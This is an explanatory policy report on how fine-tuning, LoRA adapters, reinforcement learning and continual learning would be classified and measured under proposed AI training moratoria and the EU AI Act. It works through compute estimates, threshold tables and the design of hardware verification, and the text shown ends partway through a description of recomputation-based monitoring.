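# Fine-tuning, adapters and continual learning under an AI training moratorium

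## Fine-tuning, adapters and continual learning, and what a training moratorium would forbid

A training moratorium is an agreement that forbids AI training above a stated limit but lets people keep using existing models. Training changes a model, while using it, which engineers call inference or serving, normally does not. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, is hard to classify because it changes the model but may take no more computing than ordinary use.

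Suppose an insurance company rents an existing model from a cloud provider, which runs it on a cluster declared to inspectors as serving hardware. The company wants claim letters in its house style, so it uploads several years of old letters. The provider trains the model on them overnight, on the same chips, and serves the result in the morning. This is a routine purchase. Together AI, a cloud company, sells data upload, training, hosting and inference as one service.

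Whether the insurer's job breaks a training ban depends on the clause. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on superintelligence, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists fine-tuning among the examples. By that definition the job is training. But draft agreements also set limits by size, in FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid further training of existing models that uses more than 1e23 FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros. The insurer's job uses about 4e18, some 24,000 times less. The job also contradicts the provider's statement to inspectors that the chips it ran on overnight only serve models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes separate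 limits on training and inference, adds the compute of fine-tuning to the base model's total. If the base model were already at the limit, fine-tuning it on even a few claim letters would exceed it.

The declaration matters because verifying such an agreement starts with the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a scheme in which countries locate AI chips and each operator (the party running the hardware) keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier (the party checking compliance) confirms the register and makes sure the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. A declared inference cluster is a group of chips that the operator has registered as used only to serve models. Scher and Thiergart had large pre-training runs in mind, and noted that agreements might later have to cover post-training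 as well. A fine-tuning job of a few minutes or hours is much smaller than the runs their scheme was designed to detect.

### What training does that serving leaves out

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. The matrices are large tables that hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior. Each layer of the model has several matrices. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by its matrices and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. This process is called the forward pass.

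Serving a model consists of forward passes, which don't change its weights. The server processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then produces the answer one token at a time (decode), with another forward pass for each token.

Training begins with the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass and an optimizer step. After the forward pass, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. These values make up the gradient. The optimizer step then moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this cycle over the whole dataset, often more than once.

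*Tinker*, a commercial training service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, offers these steps as separate commands. The first runs the forward and backward passes, the second updates the weights and the third generates text. Only the second changes the weights, and a customer who uses only the third is doing inference.

Training and inference are harder to separate inside the machine. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds fine-tuning to three existing serving engines. The forward pass of adapter training is structurally the same computation as prefill, so the system puts training examples into the same batch as customers' prompts and saves the intermediate results. A separate process carries out the backward pass and the weight update, and gives way whenever new requests arrive. In the usage records of one company's coding assistant, about 40% of the capacity of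 the GPUs (the chips that do this work) was idle on average. Other companies' figures may differ, but operators generally buy enough hardware for peak demand and have some to spare at other times. An inference cluster can therefore use its spare capacity for training and still answer customers on time, without extra machines.

### Kinds of training, and some things that only look like it

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. One open model from Thinking Machines was trained on more than 45 trillion tokens, according to *Inkling*, a page by the hosting company Doubleword. All later training is post-training. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It extends the term "post-training" to cover training of any size on a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

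Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and it produces a complete new model as large as the original. Together AI recommends it for customers who need a substantial change in behavior, and suggests adapters, discussed below, for those who want a new style, format or vocabulary.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program scores each one, for instance by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In one experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of adapter training, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 rollouts. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese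 developer DeepSeek, took 5.3 million rollouts.

Much of this work is inference. *MinT* (2026) describes a training and serving system from the research group Mind Lab that runs in a cycle. An ordinary inference engine generates the rollouts with the current version of an adapter. A trainer recomputes how probable each token in them was, applies the scores and updates the adapter. The system then exports the new version to the inference engine, which generates the next batch. Someone watching only the inference engine would see it answer a long series of prompts and occasionally load a small file.

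Personalization can be done with or without training, and a moratorium would treat the two differently even though they might look alike to the user. A chatbot that remembers a user's name and preferences usually does so without training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, describes how Anthropic stores such facts in a separate database, which Claude consults as it would an attached file. This leaves the weights unchanged, as does writing a longer prompt or giving the model documents to search. But a provider could also train a small adapter on each user's history, which is training by any of the definitions above.

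Continual learning is learning that goes on after deployment, so that a model keeps what it gains from use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the same weights held before. Transformer reported that developers froze the weights of frontier models at deployment, and described research designs that would loosen this, such as Google's Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the main model stays fixed. Such a design is difficult for a moratorium because the serving program itself changes weights, a little at a time, for as long as it runs, so there is no separate training job to declare or forbid.

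### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights. The trainer leaves the original weights alone and adjusts only the additions. The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, and the narrow dimension they share is the rank. Suppose W is 8,192 by 8,192, which makes 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so each holds 131,072 weights. The adapter for this matrix therefore has 262,144 weights, or 0.39% as many as W. (In practice the program also multiplies BA by a constant, which does not affect the count.) B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original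 until training changes B.

That share is ordinary for commercial work. Together AI, where LoRA is the default, says its adapters train 0.1% to 1% of the weights that full fine-tuning would. But the customer or the provider chooses the rank, and a high rank can make an adapter large. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Thinking Machines counts about 3 million adapter weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, which is nearly 9% of the model. A rule that exempted adapters by name would therefore exempt some large ones. How much a model can learn through an adapter does not depend on the adapter's size alone.

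Adapters also need much less memory to train. Full fine-tuning requires storing a gradient and some running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than serving uses. Thinking Machines estimate that it usually takes about ten times as many chips as generating text from the same model. LoRA requires storing these values only for the adapter, so training fits on a set of chips only slightly larger than the one that serves the model. A cluster sized for inference may therefore be too small to fine-tune a large model in full but still able to train adapters for it with little trouble.

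An operator can keep a trained adapter separate or merge it into the model by computing W + BA once and storing the result, which has the same shape and size as the original weights and runs at the same speed. Together AI lets customers who return for more training either continue training the old adapter or merge it into the base weights and train from the merged model. A series of such jobs produces a model lineage, which is a base model together with every model derived from it. After a merge, an inspector cannot infer anything about earlier changes from the size of the latest adapter.

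### Many customers on one server

Keeping adapters separate from the base weights lets one server hold a great many of them. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how the server gathers requests from different customers into one batch and multiplies all their inputs by the shared base weights, which is most of the computation. For each request, the server then computes a small term from that customer's adapter and adds it to the result.

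Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that takes up 350 gigabytes, would need about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full models. *S-LoRA* (2023) showed a system that keeps the adapters in the server's main memory, copies to the GPU the ones that current requests need, and serves thousands from a single GPU.

Companies run their services this way. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, examined a week of records from an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in service, including hundreds on some of its base models. On one popular model, the five busiest adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and most of the others each received well under 1%. *MinT* describes a stored catalog of a million adapters, though each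 server loads only a small selection at a time.

So a cluster may be running several hundred somewhat different models, each made by applying an adapter to the same base, and the set may change during the day. A new adapter arrives as a file, which the operator may have trained on the cluster, trained elsewhere, or kept from before the moratorium. Loading it changes the behavior of the service but requires no training on the cluster. A rule against training on serving hardware would therefore prohibit different activities from a rule against changing the models on it.

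A company can also keep serving tuned models after it stops letting customers make new ones, as OpenAI soon will. OpenAI has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. This will leave customers in roughly the position a strict moratorium would, although no treaty requires it.

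### How much compute a customer job takes

The compute for most fine-tuning jobs can be estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens. Full fine-tuning takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass uses 2 of these, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses the other 4, because it does two calculations of the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to work out the gradient for the weights.

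LoRA skips the last of these calculations for the frozen weights, which don't change. It still has to carry the error back through them because adapters in earlier layers need it. That leaves about 4 FLOP per weight. The adapter's own arithmetic adds very little. For the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix at rank 16, the formula in *LoRA Without Regret* gives 4.02 FLOP per original weight instead of 4. The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on any one token, the rule counts only the active parameters.

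Now suppose the insurer's model has 70 billion parameters and the job runs through 10 million tokens, perhaps 7 million words. Full fine-tuning takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2e18 FLOP

and LoRA takes 4 × 70 billion × 10 million = 2.8e18 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, could do the full version in under five minutes at their rated speed, though real jobs run well below that. Serving costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the same 4.2e18 FLOP would also process 30 million tokens of ordinary requests. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took about 3e24 FLOP to train, or roughly 700,000 times as much.

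The token count in this calculation includes every pass over the data. Together AI's *Pricing* multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes and adds any tokens used for evaluation, so a customer who makes three passes over 3 million tokens of documents processes close to 10 million. Some jobs are much larger. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, used as many as 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each to tune models that write clinical notes. One pass over that many examples processes about 180 million tokens, which would take about 5e19 FLOP with LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model.

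Customers can do this cheaply even with very large models. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed LoRA training for models ranging from 4 billion parameters to Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Training on Kimi-K3.1-Pro cost $32 per million tokens. A 10-million-token job would therefore cost $320 and, by the rule above, use about 4.2e18 FLOP, the same as full fine-tuning of the insurer's smaller model.

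Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to generate its own training text. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 4 or 6. If the 320,000 rollouts in the Thinking Machines experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, the run on its 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.5e19 FLOP, a third of it for generation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters, and its 5.3 million rollouts would take about 8e21 FLOP if they averaged 5,000 tokens. Both rollout lengths are assumptions, and the totals are proportional to them.

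The table compares these activities. The figures are for a model with 70 billion parameters unless the row names another model. The row for a single user's adapter is an illustration.

| Activity | Do weights change? | Typical compute (FLOP) | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a request | No | 1.4e14 for 1,000 tokens | Anyone who runs a model |
| Longer prompts, document search, chat memory | No | Same rate per token as any request | Users and app developers |
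| Adapter for a single user | Adapter only | 2.8e17 for 1 million tokens | A provider, on the user's behalf |
| LoRA fine-tuning for a business | Adapter only | 2.8e18 for 10 million tokens; 5e19 for 180 million | Customers of fine-tuning services |
| Full fine-tuning for a business | All | 4.2e18 for 10 million tokens; 7.6e19 for 180 million | Customers who need a larger change |
| Small reinforcement learning run | Adapter only | About 1.5e19 (8-billion-parameter model) | Researchers and some customers |
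| Large reinforcement learning run | All | About 8e21 (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | AI developers |
| Continual learning | Some or all, repeatedly | No fixed total; grows with use | Researchers and AI developers |
| Pre-training | All | 3e24 (DeepSeek-V3); 1.1e25 (Inkling) | AI developers with large clusters |

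## The view that small updates should be allowed below a compute limit

One proposal is to count every change to a model's weights as training, whatever method produces it, but to ban only runs that use more than a set amount of compute. The insurer's overnight job would then count as training but still be allowed. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Even so, the agreement they drafted in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let the insurer run its job without telling anyone.

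### Why allow small jobs at all

Before starting a run, an operator can work out how much compute it will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the resulting model will be able to do. In a post explaining its numbers, MIRI wrote that it would rather limit capabilities directly, but that developers only learn what a model can do after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Rules based on capability tests have the same problem.

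The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One is the familiar rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the share of that speed the chips reach. If the insurer's provider uses 16 H100s at 30% of their peak speed, the full fine-tuning job of 4.2e18 FLOP takes about 15 minutes. The provider knows the size of the dataset from the customer's order and the chip-time from its own schedule, so an auditor with both records can estimate the compute from each and compare the results. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, which is close enough for a job thousands of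 times smaller than the limit.

Many companies also use small updates to fit AI to their work. The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that, according to a Commission spokesperson, many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and those that make only small modifications should not carry an undue burden. The same reasoning supports exempting customer fine-tuning from a moratorium. The insurer, for example, wants letters that sound like its own, and its old letters contain little that would make a model better at AI research.

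A ban on every weight update would also be very hard to enforce. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitoring, partly because small clusters are hard to find. MIRI's team thinks inspectors could locate data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about 1,000, and expects real difficulty below 100. Anyone can download the weights of many strong models. A provider barred from tuning a model on its monitored cluster could tune it on a small machine elsewhere and bring back the adapter as a file. A total ban would therefore mainly stop the jobs that operators run openly and record.

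### What the MIRI draft bans and permits

The draft defines a training run in the same words as the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, so fine-tuning counts. An adapter counts too, because the definition covers any numbers that specify how information passes through the network.

Like that treaty, the draft treats any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. Otherwise a developer could take a model from 2025, resume its pre-training on fresh text and claim the higher pre-training limit.

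The limits then work as follows.

| Compute of a single run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training, or any training of a model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1e22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 1e24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so training in an 8-bit number format does not lower an operator's count. Each limit applies to a single run, which leaves open how to count a series of runs.

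The training article's rules are the same wherever a run takes place. Large clusters must be in declared facilities, where inspectors can confirm that the chips are not being used for prohibited training, and a job below 1e22 FLOP is not prohibited. The draft would therefore allow the insurer's job on the provider's serving cluster, unless the provider had separately promised to use the cluster only for serving models.

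The procedure for training runs above 1e22 FLOP is demanding. Before a run starts, the operator's government must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. During training, the Technical Body can call for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model's abilities or behavior look worrying.

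The inspectors also check the code against a list of approved techniques. The agreement restricts research into better training methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm in a declared run would be evidence of such research. MIRI expects the list to include methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. Runs below 1e22 FLOP need not follow the list, but the research restrictions still apply to them. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026 with the same thresholds, restricts research into any training method that would dramatically cut the compute needed for general-purpose systems. A tiny experiment on such a method could therefore break the agreement, even though a much larger fine-tuning job using standard methods would not.

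The Technical Body can also grant carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Its Director-General must judge the activity safe, and any member of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) can veto the decision. A carve-out may permit a supervised run above 1e24 FLOP, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP.

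The separate cap on post-training exists because of models that people already have. By the MIRI team's count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them. The team reasoned that an agreement could not stop people from using those models but could stop people from modifying them heavily. The cap's wording is broader than this reason requires, because it covers every run after pre-training, including runs on models made lawfully under the agreement. A company that pre-trained a new model with 5e23 FLOP could use no more than 1e23 FLOP on any later run.

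The online treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It has the same three numbers but an easier approval process. An international agency reviews each report, and the operator may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, though governments can appeal against excessive delay. The online draft has no list of approved techniques and does not require American and Chinese inspectors to sign off. The agency also keeps details of declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the Technical Body in the November 2025 version shares them with both governments. Carve-outs, however, need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. A company that tunes models on trade secrets might care more about these differences than about the size of the cap.

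### How much training fits under the caps

For full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters, the post-training cap allows

1e23 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 238 billion tokens

in a single run. That is the text of some 1.7 million books of 100,000 words each. With LoRA, the same cap allows about 357 billion tokens. The lower limit of 1e22 FLOP, up to which nobody has to ask permission, allows 24 billion tokens of full fine-tuning. Baseten's clinical-notes job, at about 180 million tokens, would fit into that more than 130 times.

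The compute limit allows fewer tokens for larger models, as the table shows. The last column uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to generate each token of a rollout and 6 to train on it.

| Active parameters | Full fine-tuning without approval (1e22) | Full fine-tuning at the post-training cap (1e23) | Reinforcement learning at the cap, counting rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
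| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 45 billion | 450 billion | 338 billion |
| 70 billion | 24 billion | 238 billion | 179 billion |
| 104 billion (Kimi-K3.1-Pro) | 16 billion | 160 billion | 120 billion |

A customer would spend about $770,000 on LoRA training for Kimi-K3.1-Pro before reaching 1e22 FLOP, at the price Thinking Machines listed in November 2026. Someone who rented chips directly and used them efficiently would pay much less. MIRI puts the cost of a 1e24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, which implies roughly $10,000 for 1e22 FLOP if cost rises in proportion to compute.

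Some commercial post-training is far larger than anything the insurer would buy. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) cites a Cursor executive who said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into the base. Cursor's own training accounted for the rest, about three times the compute used for the base model.

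Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so Cursor's share would have stayed under 1e23 FLOP only if Moonshot had trained the base on fewer than about 174 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion. Moonshot almost certainly used far more than the threshold too, so the MIRI cap would forbid a single post-training run the size of Cursor's.

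### DeepSeek-R1 and whether rollouts count

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3, is a harder case because estimates of the compute used for its reinforcement learning fall on both sides of the MIRI cap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts this compute at about 6e23 FLOP, based on roughly 2 trillion generated tokens. That would be about 20% of the compute for V3's pre-training and six times the cap.

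The chip time that DeepSeek later disclosed suggests a smaller run. The technical summary *DeepSeek R1* lists 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating data and 41,000 for R1 itself. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* takes an H800's peak speed as 9.89e14 FLOP per second and assumes that reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20% of that peak. The hardware formula, which multiplies chip time by the speed achieved, then gives between 2.6e22 and 1e23 FLOP for all three stages together.

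The lower range is more credible. Even at their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done only about 5.2e23 FLOP in that time, less than the earlier estimate. Eight-bit arithmetic would raise that maximum, but a reinforcement learning run would still have to use the chips unusually well to reach 6e23. The rough estimate for R1-Zero based on its rollout count is lower still, at 8e21 FLOP. So the draft would probably allow another R1-sized project on an old model, but inspectors would almost certainly have to approve it first.

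Whether a reinforcement learning run stays under the cap can depend on whether its rollouts, the attempts the model generates, count toward the total. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training run but does not state whether generating the attempts is part of the run. The natural reading is that it is, since the whole cycle serves to optimize the model's parameters. An operator close to the limit could argue that generation is serving rather than training, because it changes no weights and happens on an ordinary inference engine.

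If the trainer uses every rollout once, generation accounts for 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or a quarter. Leaving it out would cut Epoch's first estimate for R1 to about 4.5e23, still well over the cap, and the top of the chip-hour range to about 8e22, which is under the cap. Leaving out generation makes a much bigger difference when a developer discards most rollouts. With ten rollouts generated for every one used in training, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, or 77% of the total.

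The European Commission counts the compute used to privately generate synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, toward the cumulative total that decides whether a model falls into the EU's highest-risk class. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A moratorium would need a similar clause. Otherwise a developer could do most of a reinforcement learning run on serving hardware and leave that compute out of the total.

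### Banning only new models beyond the frontier

Others would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. MIRI's bans training above 1e24 FLOP, another bans it above 1e25, and the other two ban it above 1e27. Only MIRI's has a hard cap on post-training.

With 1e25 FLOP, a developer could fully fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens, more than all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data. No ordinary customer would come near such a limit unless the rule also counted the compute used to train the base model. *Keep the Future Human*, one of the two proposals with a limit of 1e27, does count that compute.

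The argument for this looser version is that the danger lies in models more capable than any that exist now. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on MIRI's plan and describes the goal as keeping governments able to restrict further frontier development if they decide its risks are unacceptable. That goal alone doesn't justify policing a small fine-tuning job for claim letters, or even a fairly large one that turns an existing model into a better legal assistant. Inspectors could concentrate on the few companies able to train a new frontier model.

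However, a developer can also get past the frontier by modifying a model that is already at it. R1's reinforcement learning took at most a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training, by the highest estimate, and people treated the resulting model as new. A ban on new models therefore has to specify how much modification makes a model new. The European Commission has written such a test, though for a different purpose.

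### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 1e23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

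Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The Commission chose this figure because it expects a change of that size to significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It made the limit relative because training on the same dataset takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would apply unequally to models of different sizes.

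A company that fully fine-tunes a model reaches the limit after processing about a third as many tokens as the original training did. With LoRA, it reaches the limit at about half the original number, because each token takes less compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit is about 1e24 FLOP, which is ten times MIRI's post-training cap and allows nearly 5 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning. If another company had carried out R1's reinforcement learning on V3, it would have stayed below the limit even on Epoch's high estimate, but Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 used about nine times the allowed share.

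A company may not know how much compute the original took and may be unable to estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3e24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk
- about 3.3e22 FLOP if it does not.

These defaults fall on either side of MIRI's cap. On a 70-billion-parameter model, 3.3e22 FLOP is about 79 billion tokens of full fine-tuning.

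A company that crosses the line may go on training and selling the model, but it takes on legal duties. It must document its modification, have a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only in "exceptional circumstances", and most fine-tuning is not expected to have this effect.

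The one-third test applies only to outside companies. The law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025) that later training by the original provider belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. That makes sense in the AI Act, where the original provider already has the duties, but a moratorium that borrowed the rule unchanged would let the developers with the most compute update their own models without limit.

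Responsibility for small changes is also unclear. Orrick's 2025 *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (general-purpose AI models) argues that when a modification stays below the one-third threshold, the guidelines do not state who must update the documentation, even though fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks. In jobs like the insurer's, it is also unclear who counts as the modifier, because the customer supplies the data while the cloud company runs the training and holds the weights. The Commission decides this case by case and regards control of the weights as an important factor.

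The guidelines date from July 2025 and are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they set out the interpretation on which the European Commission bases its enforcement, and the Commission was still publishing the original text in late August 2026. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the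 Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Arbitrary, too low or too high

Critics can fairly call any such number arbitrary. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. Its limit of 1e24 FLOP is a guess with some safety margin, set a little below the compute used to train models such as DeepSeek-V3 that the team did not consider dangerous. The 1e23 cap is less well justified, because the draft's notes explain why old models need a cap but not why it should be 1e23 instead of half or five times as much.

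A rough number may still be better than none. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Nothing physical changes at 150 kilotons, but a number leaves the parties less to argue about than a word like "large". A numerical limit can also be adjusted. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body adjusts the limits based on its tests of models trained under the agreement, and in an emergency its Director-General can change them immediately for 30 days. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes how parties could raise a compute limit each time they meet an agreed condition.

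One commenter on MIRI's post argued that regulators would find 1e24 FLOP far too low. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 1e25, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies from 1e26. Those laws impose duties rather than prohibit training, so a legislature might reasonably choose a different number for a ban. Under the cap, companies like Cursor would lose a way of making products and nobody could train a new model as large as those of 2025, but ordinary customers would hardly notice a change.

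Some would run into the approval process first. A hospital group that wanted to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of patient records would use about 1.3e22 FLOP and would have to open those records to foreign inspectors. Under the draft, the inspectors' access would be supervised and logged, and they could not take data away. The draft also suggests an exemption for medical technology. Even so, a hospital might train on less data to stay below the approval threshold.

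The opposite complaint, that the limits are too high, is more serious for a moratorium. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and believes it has fallen faster recently, so a limit chosen today would permit more capable models by the time an agreement took effect. Another commenter thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with as little as 1e20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. The commenter recognized that no compute limit could be enforced at that level. The insurer's job would use only about 24 times less compute than that.

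The post-training cap also fits badly with the draft's allowance for unmonitored chips. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach 1e24. The team uses the two-year figure to argue that using undeclared hardware to break the training ban would be somewhat impractical. But the same chips would reach the post-training cap in about 73 days, so a group with a downloaded model and about $500,000 worth of chips could exceed it, provided the training fit in the chips' memory, which adapters make easier.

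A fixed cap also does not adjust for how capable the model already is. The same 1e23 FLOP applies to a weak model and to the strongest one released, although the strongest needs much less improvement to become dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits that depend on existing models being safe enough to leave in use when the agreement takes effect. It acknowledges that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, limits on training will not be enough and governments will have to control inference too.

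## The view that serving hardware should run only approved, unchanging models

A stricter proposal would ban all weight updates on hardware declared for inference and allow each serving cluster to run only models on an approved list. The provider could not train the insurer's adapter on its serving chips, however little compute the job took. It also could not load an adapter trained elsewhere until the verifier had added it to the list.

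The most detailed design for checking such a rule is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), by a researcher at MIRI, whose own draft treaty would permit the insurer's job. The paper describes a monitoring system that rival governments could add to existing data centers. One of its sample rules is that developers may deploy only listed AI systems, even inside their own companies. A list of exact models effectively freezes them, because a model with new weights is no longer the one on the list, though the paper does not propose freezing models.

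### Why a yes-or-no rule is easier to check

An inspector enforcing a ban on weight updates only has to find one to establish a violation. Under a compute limit, the inspector also has to work out how large the update was, whether it belonged to the same run as other updates and whether its rollouts count. Arms control has used both kinds of rule. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests required estimates of the size of each explosion. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so a single one would have been a violation. According to Uppsala University (2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and confirmed that no truck leaving it carried a banned SS-20.

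A ban on all updates would also deny operators the excuse that a large training run was a batch of small customer jobs, since those jobs would be violations too. Under MIRI's draft, an operator could use that excuse. Ten thousand LoRA jobs like the insurer's would not need approval, though together they would take 2.8e22 FLOP, nearly three times the amount at which the draft requires approval for a single run.

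Cankaya argues that a model's total training compute and a cluster's split between training and inference are both too coarse as checks. Neither shows which model answered a request, so an operator could report both correctly and still run an unapproved model. The system therefore needs records that identify every forward pass.

This is an assertion in a working draft that is open to correction, and it concerns a wider set of rules than a training limit. But for small jobs the arithmetic supports it. If auditors could account for 99% of the compute on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1,000 chips, at 30% of their rated speed, could do about 2.6e22 FLOP in a day. That is enough for about 9,000 jobs like the insurer's, and in four days the chips would reach MIRI's post-training cap.

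### How recomputation works

The system records all the traffic of a group of servers and later reruns a random sample of it. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that bandwidth limits restrict only the amount of data, whereas this method examines the content.

1. A network tap, a simple device on the cables between the servers and the outside, copies everything that passes, including prompts, answers and model files.
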